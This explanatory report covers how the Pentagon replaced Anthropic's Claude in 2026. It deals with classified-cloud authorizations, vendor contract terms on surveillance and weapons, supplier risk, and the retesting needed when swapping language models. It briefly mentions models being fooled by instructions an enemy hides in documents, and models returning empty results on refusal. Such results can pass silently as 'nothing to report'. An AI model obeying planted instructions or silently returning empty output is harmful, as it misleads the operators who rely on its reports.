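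Which organizations can use a service depends on who signs its authorization. If an Army official signs, for example, only the Army can use it. If DISA and the Pentagon's chief information officer have made a service available to the whole department, every component can rely on a single "enterprise" authorization. That would make a large difference when dozens of organizations need to replace the same model.

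Before full approval, a cloud service in a military data center can get an interim authority to test, which allows it to connect to the network for testing only. It still needs an authorization to operate before people use it for real work. An AI company can therefore truthfully say that its model is running on a secret network before anyone is allowed to rely on it for an operation.

A secure cloud can still open a path into a military network, so its connection has to be assessed separately. DISA's guide says that its review of a cloud does not establish that the service meets all the policies for joining NIPRNet, the Pentagon's main unclassified network. On the unclassified side, traffic passes through guarded gateways, and reviewers check that a provider's internet connections cannot become a back door. A level 6 service uses private circuits to SIPRNet instead. It is much easier to extend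 a system that already has an approved connection, which is another reason to put a new model inside an existing product.

### Moving a model onto a closed network

An AI company normally runs its models in data centers, and customers send requests over the internet. A closed network isn't connected to the internet, so the company or its partner has to install the model inside the network.

The main files to move are the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its answers. Staff typically carry the files across on physical storage or send them through equipment that lets data pass in only one direction. They scan the files before the transfer and check afterward that nothing has changed. They also have to move the software that runs the model, along with local substitutes for anything it usually fetches from the internet.

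Copying a model onto a classified network is easier than running it there. AI companies generally don't publish the sizes of their newest models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To answer requests quickly, however, the model has to be held in the memory of specialized processors. If each processor holds 192 gigabytes, one copy needs at least six of them, and that leaves little room for the long documents an analyst might want to give it. Thousands of users would need many copies. A commercial cloud can shift spare processors to whichever customer is busy, but a secret cloud can use only the processors in its own facilities.

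Google's product for this purpose is Google Distributed Cloud, which can run without any connection to the internet or to Google. *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (Palmer, 2025) describes versions for full data centers and a portable one that troops can carry in a rugged case and leave disconnected indefinitely. The portable version can run speech recognition, translation and similar tools in the field, but a leading language model needs racks of processors.

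A deployed model is static, so someone has to deliver new weights for each new version. Much of the earlier approval should still apply, because the building, the servers and the connection are the same. But earlier tests of the model's behavior are weak evidence about the new version, which might refuse requests that the old one accepted or be easier to fool with instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document.

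These delays are visible even on unclassified systems. When ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil, it ran on GPT-5.4 Terra. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra was to follow "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Michael told reporters in September that the leading AI company can change monthly or even weekly, Vincent reported. If each new version took half a year to approve, the military would always be using a model well behind the best available, no matter how many suppliers it had.

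### What approvals did the replacements have?

OpenAI and Google both had models in clouds approved at the secret and top secret levels about a year before the break with Anthropic, so they were in a much better position than the news coverage of February 2026 suggested.

OpenAI's models reached classified networks through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. By Microsoft's account in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025), the service received approval for FedRAMP High and levels 4 and 5 in September 2024, top secret authorization early in 2025, and DISA's level 6 authorization at the beginning of February 2025. DefenseScoop identified the model in the top secret cloud as GPT-4o. Microsoft's approval did not cover Amazon's cloud, so Amazon later obtained its own to offer OpenAI models at levels 4 and 5. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT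 OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that approval on 25 June.

Google owns both the cloud and the model. Its isolated cloud had permission to host top secret Pentagon work by April 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* from that month. The level 6 authorization followed in May 2025, and Palmer wrote in the announcement that Gemini models were "available now at IL6 and TS", meaning secret and top secret. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services covered by the level 6 authorization. It does not give version numbers, so it is hard to tell how recent those models are.

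xAI signed an agreement for classified use of Grok in February 2026, and Grok joined GenAI.mil at level 5 on 31 August. No level 6 or top secret authorization covering Grok seems to have been publicly announced.

| Model maker | Unclassified, up to level 5 | Secret, level 6 | Top secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 (Microsoft's cloud), June 2026 (Amazon's cloud), August 2026 (GenAI.mil) | February 2025 (Microsoft's cloud) | January 2025 (Microsoft's cloud) |
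| Google | December 2025 (GenAI.mil) | May 2025 (Google's isolated cloud) | By May 2025 (Google's isolated cloud) |
| xAI | August 2026 (GenAI.mil) | No public date | No public date |

These dates are hard to reconcile with the usual account that Claude was the only model available on the classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) also gave that account on 23 February.

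Both can be true if "available" means that military users had a working product in front of them. Microsoft's authorization allowed an organization to run GPT-4o on a secret cloud, but someone still had to pay for it, connect it to the right data, get an authorization to operate for the resulting system and train people to use it. Palantir had done this with Claude in Maven, and there is little sign that anyone had done it on the same scale with another model. Some intelligence agencies may have used OpenAI's models in the top secret cloud without attracting attention. The claim about Claude may also have been too broad.

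### From a signed agreement to a working system

After February, agreements came faster than working systems. OpenAI agreed on 27 February to deploy its models on the classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The Pentagon's 1 May release on its agreements with eight companies says the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products, and it does not mention any new security approval. Federal News Network noted that it was unclear when the models would be available on classified networks.

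Grok's path to GenAI.mil suggests how long the wait can be. Pentagon leaders had said that Grok would join the portal in "early 2026", according to a news item carried by JTNC, a Pentagon networking center. It did not arrive until the end of August, even for unclassified work. Gemini had been on the portal since its launch in December 2025, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

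Better evidence that the replacements were working came on 10 September, when Michael told reporters that Maven users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them much better than Anthropic's model. He said they found Grok "way faster than both of them". Vincent does not report the classification level at which they used either model, or under which authorization. But to compare the models' speed, Maven users must have had access to both on some system.

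If Maven's move off Claude had finished months earlier, as Michael said, it probably came before ChatGPT reached the unclassified portal. Maven may have been able to switch first because Palantir could reuse so much. The system already had its connections, users and authorizations, and in April 2025 Phillips had named Palantir as an early adopter of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's secret and top secret clouds. No official has said that Maven used OpenAI's models through those clouds, but the option was available almost a year before the Pentagon needed it.

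## Which companies were brought in, and on what terms?

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. Some accounts list only seven because that morning's press release omitted Oracle. Michael's office announced on X a few hours later that Oracle had joined, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now names all eight.

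The agreements are for "lawful operational use". The release gives no prices, start dates or other terms. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still working out the details.

Eight companies did not mean eight replacements for Claude. On CNBC that day, Michael spoke of companies that sell their own closed models, infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS, and open source providers, which he called a new effort for the Pentagon. The release does not assign roles, but each company's business makes its likely role fairly clear:

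| Company | Likely role | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model maker | The GPT models behind ChatGPT |
| SpaceX | Model maker | Grok, from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX |
| Google | Model maker and cloud host | Gemini and an isolated cloud to run it on |
| Microsoft | Cloud host | Azure, which also offers OpenAI's models |
| AWS | Cloud host | Servers, and the Bedrock service for other companies' models |
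| Oracle | Cloud host | Servers and databases |
| Nvidia | Hardware and open models | AI processors and the Nemotron models |
| Reflection | Open models | No publicly released model as of July 2026 |

Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had a leading model of their own that could directly take over Claude's work. The Pentagon already knew all three. In July 2025, its chief digital and AI office had given Google, OpenAI and xAI the same kind of award as Anthropic, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025).

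An open model is one whose weights the maker publishes, so a customer can run it without the maker's help. This appeals to a customer that has just fallen out with a supplier, because the maker cannot take the model back. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, is an odd choice for this role. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon had picked a company that had yet to release any model publicly. Officials may have seen unreleased work, but Reflection was probably not going to replace Claude within six months.

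### What the contracts contain

Most public information about the contracts comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments to those agreements.

Besides building prototypes, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, train its staff, join its simulation exercises and forecast the risks of upcoming models. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions and plans. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the risks of its own products. The objection is reasonable, although the companies know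 things about their unreleased models that no outside assessor could.

The Pentagon extended these agreements to classified networks through amendments. By September the government had released only a redacted version of OpenAI's amendment, so the evidence on the three main replacements is uneven. OpenAI published some of its clauses, The Information reported parts of Google's contract, and very little is known about xAI's.

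### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the break with Anthropic. Four days earlier, a source had told Axios that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal", and The New York Times had reported that Google was nearer to one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the deal as "definitely rushed".

OpenAI published the main clauses of its agreement the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also says it has three red lines, which prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

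The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The Pentagon writes the Department policy itself, and its directive on such weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

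OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its directive. The published text only partly supports this. It specifies the January 2023 version of the weapons directive, but elsewhere it refers only to "applicable law" and "Department policy". A lawyer could argue that those words mean the law and policy in force at the time of use.

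OpenAI has a stronger argument about where its models run. The agreement covers only cloud deployment, so the models stay in data centers and other systems send them requests. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan told Defense One (2026) that autonomous systems need the model to run "at the edge", on the weapon or close to it, and that the cloud limit therefore keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons and sensors. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a data center. But a model in a data center can still recommend targets, which other software then passes to a weapon. The limit may also make little practical difference to the Pentagon for now. A Google researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that current language models are too large and slow to put inside something like a drone.

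On surveillance, the first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. This did not address Amodei's complaint about personal data that the government can lawfully buy. On 2 March OpenAI announced new language that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI added that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted reports on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the change.

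The amendment is a real improvement, since buying the data is legal. Its weak points are the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Suppose an analyst buys phone location records to study a foreign port, and the records also cover thousands of American visitors. Officials could call the American data incidental and still let a model search all of it. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements with the eight companies allow incidental, untargeted surveillance.

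OpenAI also kept control of what it calls its safety stack, the filters and other software that check what users ask and what the model answers. It says this will let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. On a closed network, that depends on people with clearances who can see what happens there, and OpenAI promised to provide both engineers and safety researchers. The contract papers confirm that it will provide engineers, who may work at military commands. The papers also have a section titled "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' classified terms, which could still include one.

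Another document from the lawsuit, a version of OpenAI's contract, raised doubts about the safeguards. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a separate paper both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted this version. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation and said it was not the final version. The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

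The denials may well be true, but nobody had produced the final text that could confirm them. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had asked for a model that would rarely refuse. That request is not sinister in itself, because an air force has a legitimate use for help planning airstrikes, which the consumer version of ChatGPT sensibly refuses to give the public. The public documents do not show which requests the model would still refuse, which is the more important question.

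### Google's and xAI's terms

Google reached its agreement in the last week of April. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes details of the contract that The Information obtained. The two sides agree that Google's AI is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

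"Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual contract language for a prohibition. The condition about human oversight may also apply to both uses, which would make mass surveillance of Americans acceptable as long as an official supervised it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's contained no such guarantee. He said Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. But he said OpenAI had published only a smaller portion of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its assurances.

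In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This repeats the contract's condition. Google has turned down some military work, though. Tom's Hardware reported that in February the company left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Leaving a project limits Google's own participation, but it doesn't restrict what the Pentagon may do with Gemini once it has the model.

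xAI had accepted "all lawful use" by 23 February, before the other two. No published clause shows what its classified agreement says about surveillance or weapons. In their earlier talks about GenAI.mil, both Google and xAI had removed some of their models' restrictions, while OpenAI offered the standard ChatGPT with its usual safeguards, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

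The table sets the known terms beside the ones that Anthropic had insisted on.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad national security use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, even with purchased data | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
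| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Supplier's safeguards | Fewer refusals than the commercial Claude, and no way to enforce the limits | OpenAI controls them and has cleared staff on hand | Google must help adjust them on request | Not public |

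Nolan lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that agreed to terms like OpenAI's and xAI's. Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether they were identical. On the available evidence, OpenAI's and Google's differed from each other, even though OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it had.

### Did OpenAI get more protection than Anthropic?

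OpenAI claims that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It argues that other AI companies weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This fairly describes Claude Gov, which refused fewer requests and left Anthropic unable to see or stop a prohibited use. OpenAI has a safeguard that Anthropic lacked if it can run its own filters on a classified network, with its own cleared staff watching.

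OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but the terms allow all lawful purposes apart from the listed exceptions. Anthropic's two prohibitions applied whether or not the law allowed the use. OpenAI's agreement therefore looks stronger than Anthropic's on detecting violations but weaker on what would count as one. OpenAI could also use its control of the filters to block a lawful request it disliked, which would come close to the veto that Hegseth had said no vendor would ever hold. There is no public example of the two sides testing this.

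On 26 February, before OpenAI signed, Amodei objected to the terms the Pentagon was offering Anthropic, which he thought would not protect either limit. OpenAI replied to him directly that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal, that the contract made this explicit, and that fully autonomous weapons could not run on a cloud deployment. The March amendment addresses much of his point about purchased data. Restricting the model to the cloud is a weaker answer on weapons, because Amodei was worried about reliability, and a model running in a data center can also select the wrong target.

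The amendment also makes the dispute with Anthropic harder to explain. Within three days of the break, the Pentagon was willing to add an explicit limit on using purchased data to track Americans, close to what Anthropic had wanted. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms it had not offered Anthropic in February. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a similar deal, and that it had told the government it opposed the supply chain risk designation. Officials may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that might try to interpret them during an operation, which would fit Michael's account of the December meeting.

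Nolan reports dissent inside OpenAI over the deal, a boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic," and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had offered no proof that the contract would uphold the company's red lines.

Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached around a thousand. A research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI unit, wrote on X that the contract had "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Employees had been more successful in 2018, when protests led Google to leave Project Maven. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened tech workers and that Google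 had shut down many of the internal forums they had used to organize.

Congress could settle the matter by writing limits into law that apply equally to every supplier, but in April it was far from doing so, Axios reported. One advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was asking for a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, to give human operators at least a few seconds to think before approving a strike.

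### Are several suppliers safer than one?

Michael said on 1 May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In its release, the Pentagon promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", in which a customer cannot leave a supplier without great cost. Few people dispute that a second supplier protects the Pentagon if the first goes bankrupt, falls behind technically, raises its prices or walks away from a negotiation.

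The new deals also give the Pentagon more bargaining power. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". She considers this a misuse of the policy because she thinks that standard leaves room for serious violations of civil liberties. The Pentagon sees it as a normal benefit of competition. Both descriptions can be right. When every supplier accepts the same standard, the military depends less on any one of them, but no supplier's contract seriously limits lawful but dangerous uses.

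Signing eight agreements doesn't by itself let the Pentagon switch models. For one model to take over from another in the middle of an operation, both must already be on the right network, connected to the same data and tested on the same tasks. A contract for a model that is not yet installed helps in a dispute that lasts months, because the Pentagon has time to set up the replacement, but it doesn't help a commander whose model suddenly stops working. By September, Maven users had tried both ChatGPT and Grok, which was some evidence of progress, but no official has said that they could change from one to the other at will.

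Shared parts are another weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two model suppliers has an independent 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. The chance of losing both is 0.25%. If both models reach users through one integrator, which itself has a 2% chance of becoming unavailable, the chance that users lose both rises to about 2.2%. Adding a third model would only reduce it to about 2.0%. Once a customer has two good suppliers, the shared part accounts for most of the remaining risk.

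In Maven, Palantir supplies the software that connects the language models to the data. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Palantir took over Google's part in Project Maven after the 2018 protests, so Google's departure left the Pentagon dependent on Palantir. If Palantir and the Pentagon had a dispute like Anthropic's, having three language models would not help much, because users would lose the software that connects them to the data.

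Relying on one cloud is a smaller but real problem. The public authorizations for OpenAI's models on secret and top secret networks are for Microsoft's cloud, so a failure there could make the models unavailable. Gemini runs on Google's own cloud, which makes OpenAI and Google a better pair of suppliers than two companies whose models share a cloud. Moving between clouds can be difficult. Toh and Mullins warn that in some cases the military relies so heavily on a single vendor that it has little flexibility to choose another platform, and they link to a report about a custom Navy cloud that could not be moved off Azure without a rebuild. Anthropic and OpenAI also both depend on Nvidia's chips, which helped make their rapid growth possible.

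Adding suppliers also adds work. Each model needs security tests, comparisons on military tasks and people who understand its particular failures, and each company's engineers may need access to classified sites. An organization short of qualified testers might be safer with two well-tested models than with six it has barely examined. The companies could also end up doing the checking themselves. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over how the military buys, tests and oversees technology in which they have a financial stake.

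Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of the system, above all the data that models work from, while still buying commercial technology. They accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first. For the narrower problem of replacing a model, their proposal is better suited than further contracts with model makers, because it addresses the part that all the models share. The Pentagon's policy is still a clear improvement on having only Claude.

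### Openings for smaller companies

The break with Anthropic also helped some much smaller companies. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that generals, combatant commanders and investors were suddenly calling defense startups such as Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI. Smack, which had 19 employees, had announced a $32 million funding round in March. Its chief executive, Andrew Markoff, said the military was asking for demonstrations and ways to move faster. Second Front, which helps technology companies meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks, also reported a "massive increase" in demand.

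These accounts come from executives with products to sell, and they describe calls and meetings more than signed contracts. None of the three companies was in the May announcement. A 19-person startup was unlikely to replace Claude across the classified networks.

Smaller companies have a better chance at work the large ones leave alone. Defense One describes startups, including Smack, whose founders have military experience and whose battlefield tools "don't need to phone home", so troops can use them without a connection to a data center. OpenAI's cloud limit keeps its models out of this kind of equipment, but the Pentagon can still buy a model for it from a company without that limit.

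## What has to be rebuilt and tested when one model replaces another?

Installing a new model can be quick. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March 2026. If the new model is already running on the right network, a developer may only have to change the model's name in the settings. But developers wrote the prompts, and much of the software around them, by trial and error with the old model. Some of that work won't suit the new one, and developers have to test it to find out which parts.

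### What depends on a particular model

Prompts are the most obvious dependency. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a "behavioural specification" that a different model may interpret differently. A user's question often passes through several prompts. One might check that the question is acceptable, another turn it into a database search, and another write the answer. Developers have to retest each prompt with the new model.

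Tursio, a company whose software lets people search business databases in ordinary language, found that its prompt for GPT-4 didn't work the same way when it moved to newer OpenAI models. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. Tursio's old prompt never said to sort results by date when a question asked about "the last three months", so GPT-4.1 didn't, although GPT-4 had.

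Output formats matter when another program reads the answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of several versions of Claude. Some added explanations to answers that should have contained only code, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in an extra layer of data. A program written for a fixed format may fail on either change, even though a person would hardly notice it.

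A model can also call other software, for example by writing a database query for a program to run. Models differ in when they make such calls and how they fill in the details. The application's requests to the model may also need changes, because suppliers accept different settings. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that some replacement models rejected the old setting for maximum answer length, so changing the model name alone did not get the application working again.

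Retrieval settings determine which documents the software gives the model, how many, and in what order. A developer may have chosen ten short passages because the old model missed details in longer prompts, and the new model might do better with fifty. If the search uses a second model from the same supplier to compare meanings, the developer has to replace that model too and reprocess every stored document.

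Context length, the most text a model can accept at once, affects the same software. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different models divide the same text differently. A forty-page document that just fit the old model's limit may exceed the new model's, and some software then cuts off the end without warning.

Refusals can also be hard to detect. In the test of Claude versions, Claude Haiku 3.5 filled in the data, but three newer versions returned an empty result because of security concerns. Another program could easily treat an empty result as "nothing to report".

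Even the automated tests may depend on the old model. Some compare answers with its exact wording, so they fail good answers that a new model words differently. Others use a language model as the grader. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which makes customer service software, used Claude 4 Sonnet as a grader when it had to replace an older Claude model. On Verint's own test questions, the best grader accepted about 90% of the right answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. An organization that has to remove all of Anthropic's products would lose any Claude grader along with the model it was grading.

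Kim examined thousands of changes that developers published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. The results give a rough idea of how much code has to change, and the table shows the median for each type of application.

| What the application does with the model | Files changed | Lines of code added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model call other software | 5 | 63 |
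| Retrieves documents for the model | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the extra training changed the old model's weights and cannot be transferred to a different model. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic included fine-tuned prototypes. Maven retrieves documents and offers assistants that use other tools, so it belongs at least in the middle of the table. The numbers probably understate the work for a military system, because only 8% of the developers who named their new model had moved to a different supplier, and lines of code do not measure time spent on testing.

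### A worked example with 200 reports

In an invented, unclassified example, a military motor pool receives 200 vehicle inspection reports a week. A language model reads each report and fills in a form with six entries: the vehicle's number, the inspection date, the main fault, its urgency, the parts needed and whether the vehicle is safe to drive. Another program reads the forms, orders the parts and counts the available vehicles. When an inspector does not state whether a vehicle is safe to drive, the old model leaves that entry blank, and the program sends the form to a clerk.

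The developer switches to a new model and keeps the prompt. For nine reports, the new model writes a polite sentence before the form. The program cannot read those nine outputs, so it stops and displays an error. The error is a nuisance but not dangerous, because everyone can see it. The developer adds an instruction and an example of a correct form, and all 200 forms now load.

In 14 of the reports, the inspector described a fault without stating whether the vehicle was drivable, and the new model entered "yes" in all 14. Every form passes the format check because "yes" is a permitted answer, so the system seems to work. The new model may even look like an improvement, because the motor pool's count of available vehicles goes up by 14 and the clerk has fewer forms to check.

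Running both models in parallel can find this fault. For a few weeks, both process the same reports, but the motor pool acts only on the old model's forms. A program compares the two sets of forms entry by entry. The models disagree on 60 of 1,200 entries, and the clerk checks those against the original reports. The new model is right in 38 cases and the old one in 22.

The new model gets 16 more entries right overall, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. But it does worse on entries about whether a vehicle is safe to drive, where a mistake could hurt someone. These make up 14 of the 22 entries that only the old model got right.

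The developer then adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to leave the entry blank if the inspector has not answered the question. The developer has to run all 200 reports again, because a changed prompt can alter answers that used to be right. The developer should also test the prompt on the following week's reports, since it now fits the ones used to correct it.

This method cannot reveal a mistake that both models make, so the clerk should also check a random sample of the entries on which they agree. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so it helps to run the old model twice and see how often its answers differ. Even if the corrected system makes no such mistake in 200 new reports, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

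For classified work, parallel running also requires both models to be on the same classified network, with access to the same data and enough processors to run both. The phase-out gave the Pentagon some months when it could do this. Once an organization has removed Claude, it can compare a new model only with the Claude answers it saved.

### How well do prompts transfer?

Silent failures like the one in the motor pool do happen, although the best-documented ones have a different cause. For Kim's study, two people checked 180 genuine model changes by hand and found that 14, or about 8%, involved a silent failure. Typically the old model had stopped responding, and the software caught the error and displayed something plausible. One dog-breed identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Few developers seem to have had tests that would catch such failures, since only 4.5% of the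 descriptions of the code changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite.

Research also supports comparing models question by question. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model to separate real changes from chance. Some upgrades raised the average score, by up to 7.3 percentage points, but even when the average rose, the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions.

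The evidence is mixed on whether prompts tuned for one model work well on another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took prompts optimized for one model and tested them on others, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by only 1.4% on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found more variation. A prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models, while one tuned for Flash Lite gave that model the largest gain of any but made five of the others worse. A prompt's benefit to its original model is therefore a poor guide to how well it will transfer.

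Tursio's old prompts passed 98% of the company's tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. After the developers rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Small losses add up in software that calls a model many times, and each question to Tursio's product triggers 33 calls on average. To use an invented figure, if each call had an independent 99% chance of working, at least one call would fail in about 28% of questions.

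Verint's experience is the best evidence that changing models can be easy. Its question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month and used a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. The company tested 11 candidates to replace that model. Two open models from OpenAI could not reliably produce the required format, and a third model had the same trouble until Verint added examples to the prompt. But most of the rest gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku, even with the prompt written for Claude. Rewriting the prompt, by hand or with automatic tools, did not clearly improve the results further. Casey and colleagues conclude that the old prompt "generalizes surprisingly well".

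However, the service has a fairly narrow job, which is to answer from the supplied documents or report that it can't. Claude 3 Haiku was also a small model from 2024, so it was easy for newer models to beat. The Pentagon, by contrast, was replacing a leading model in software that does many different jobs.

These results suggest that a well-written prompt usually performs nearly as well, on average, after a change of model. The serious problems occur in a small share of cases, perhaps a few percent, and the average doesn't show which ones. That may be acceptable for a summary that an analyst will reread anyway, but it is a much larger problem if the output goes straight into another program or the reader has no time to check it.

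### What Palantir had to change in Maven

Palantir has published little about its work on Maven. The most detailed public description of the parts that use a language model is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads lets users work with documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to military information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who don't write code build and release their own functions that use a language model. Another feature, which helps officials decide what intelligence they may share with allies, includes a policy library that also uses a language model.

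All of these would need testing with a new model. Maven Logic may be the hardest to test because it lets users create their own functions. If many did, Palantir did not write all the prompts that depended on Claude, and someone had to find the functions that units had built and check that they still worked.

Some of Palantir's software makes the change easier. Its AI Platform sits between the language model and the rest of Maven, and commercial customers can choose from a catalog of models. Palantir calls its software "model-agnostic". A layer like this can translate requests into each supplier's format, so developers don't have to alter every program separately. But it doesn't show whether a prompt written for Claude will produce an equally good answer from GPT or Gemini. Kim found that applications with such a layer were no more likely than others to switch models before the old one shut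 down.

On 4 March, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that, according to one of their two sources, Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. They could not determine how long this would take.

They also wrote that Maven's prompts and workflows "were built using Anthropic's Claude code". This might refer to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, or to software that uses Claude. The two would need very different amounts of work, because a program that Claude Code helped to write keeps running without Claude, whereas a workflow that sends prompts to Claude stops. CSIS notes that neither the government nor its partners have said publicly whether they used Claude Code on Maven.

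Palantir and the Pentagon gave different impressions of how hard it would be to switch models. Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said on 12 March that the company's products used Anthropic's model and would probably work with others later, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Five days later Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, estimated that it would take more than a month just to begin the change. heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* quotes him as adding that work on several other models had begun and that they should be ready "very soon".

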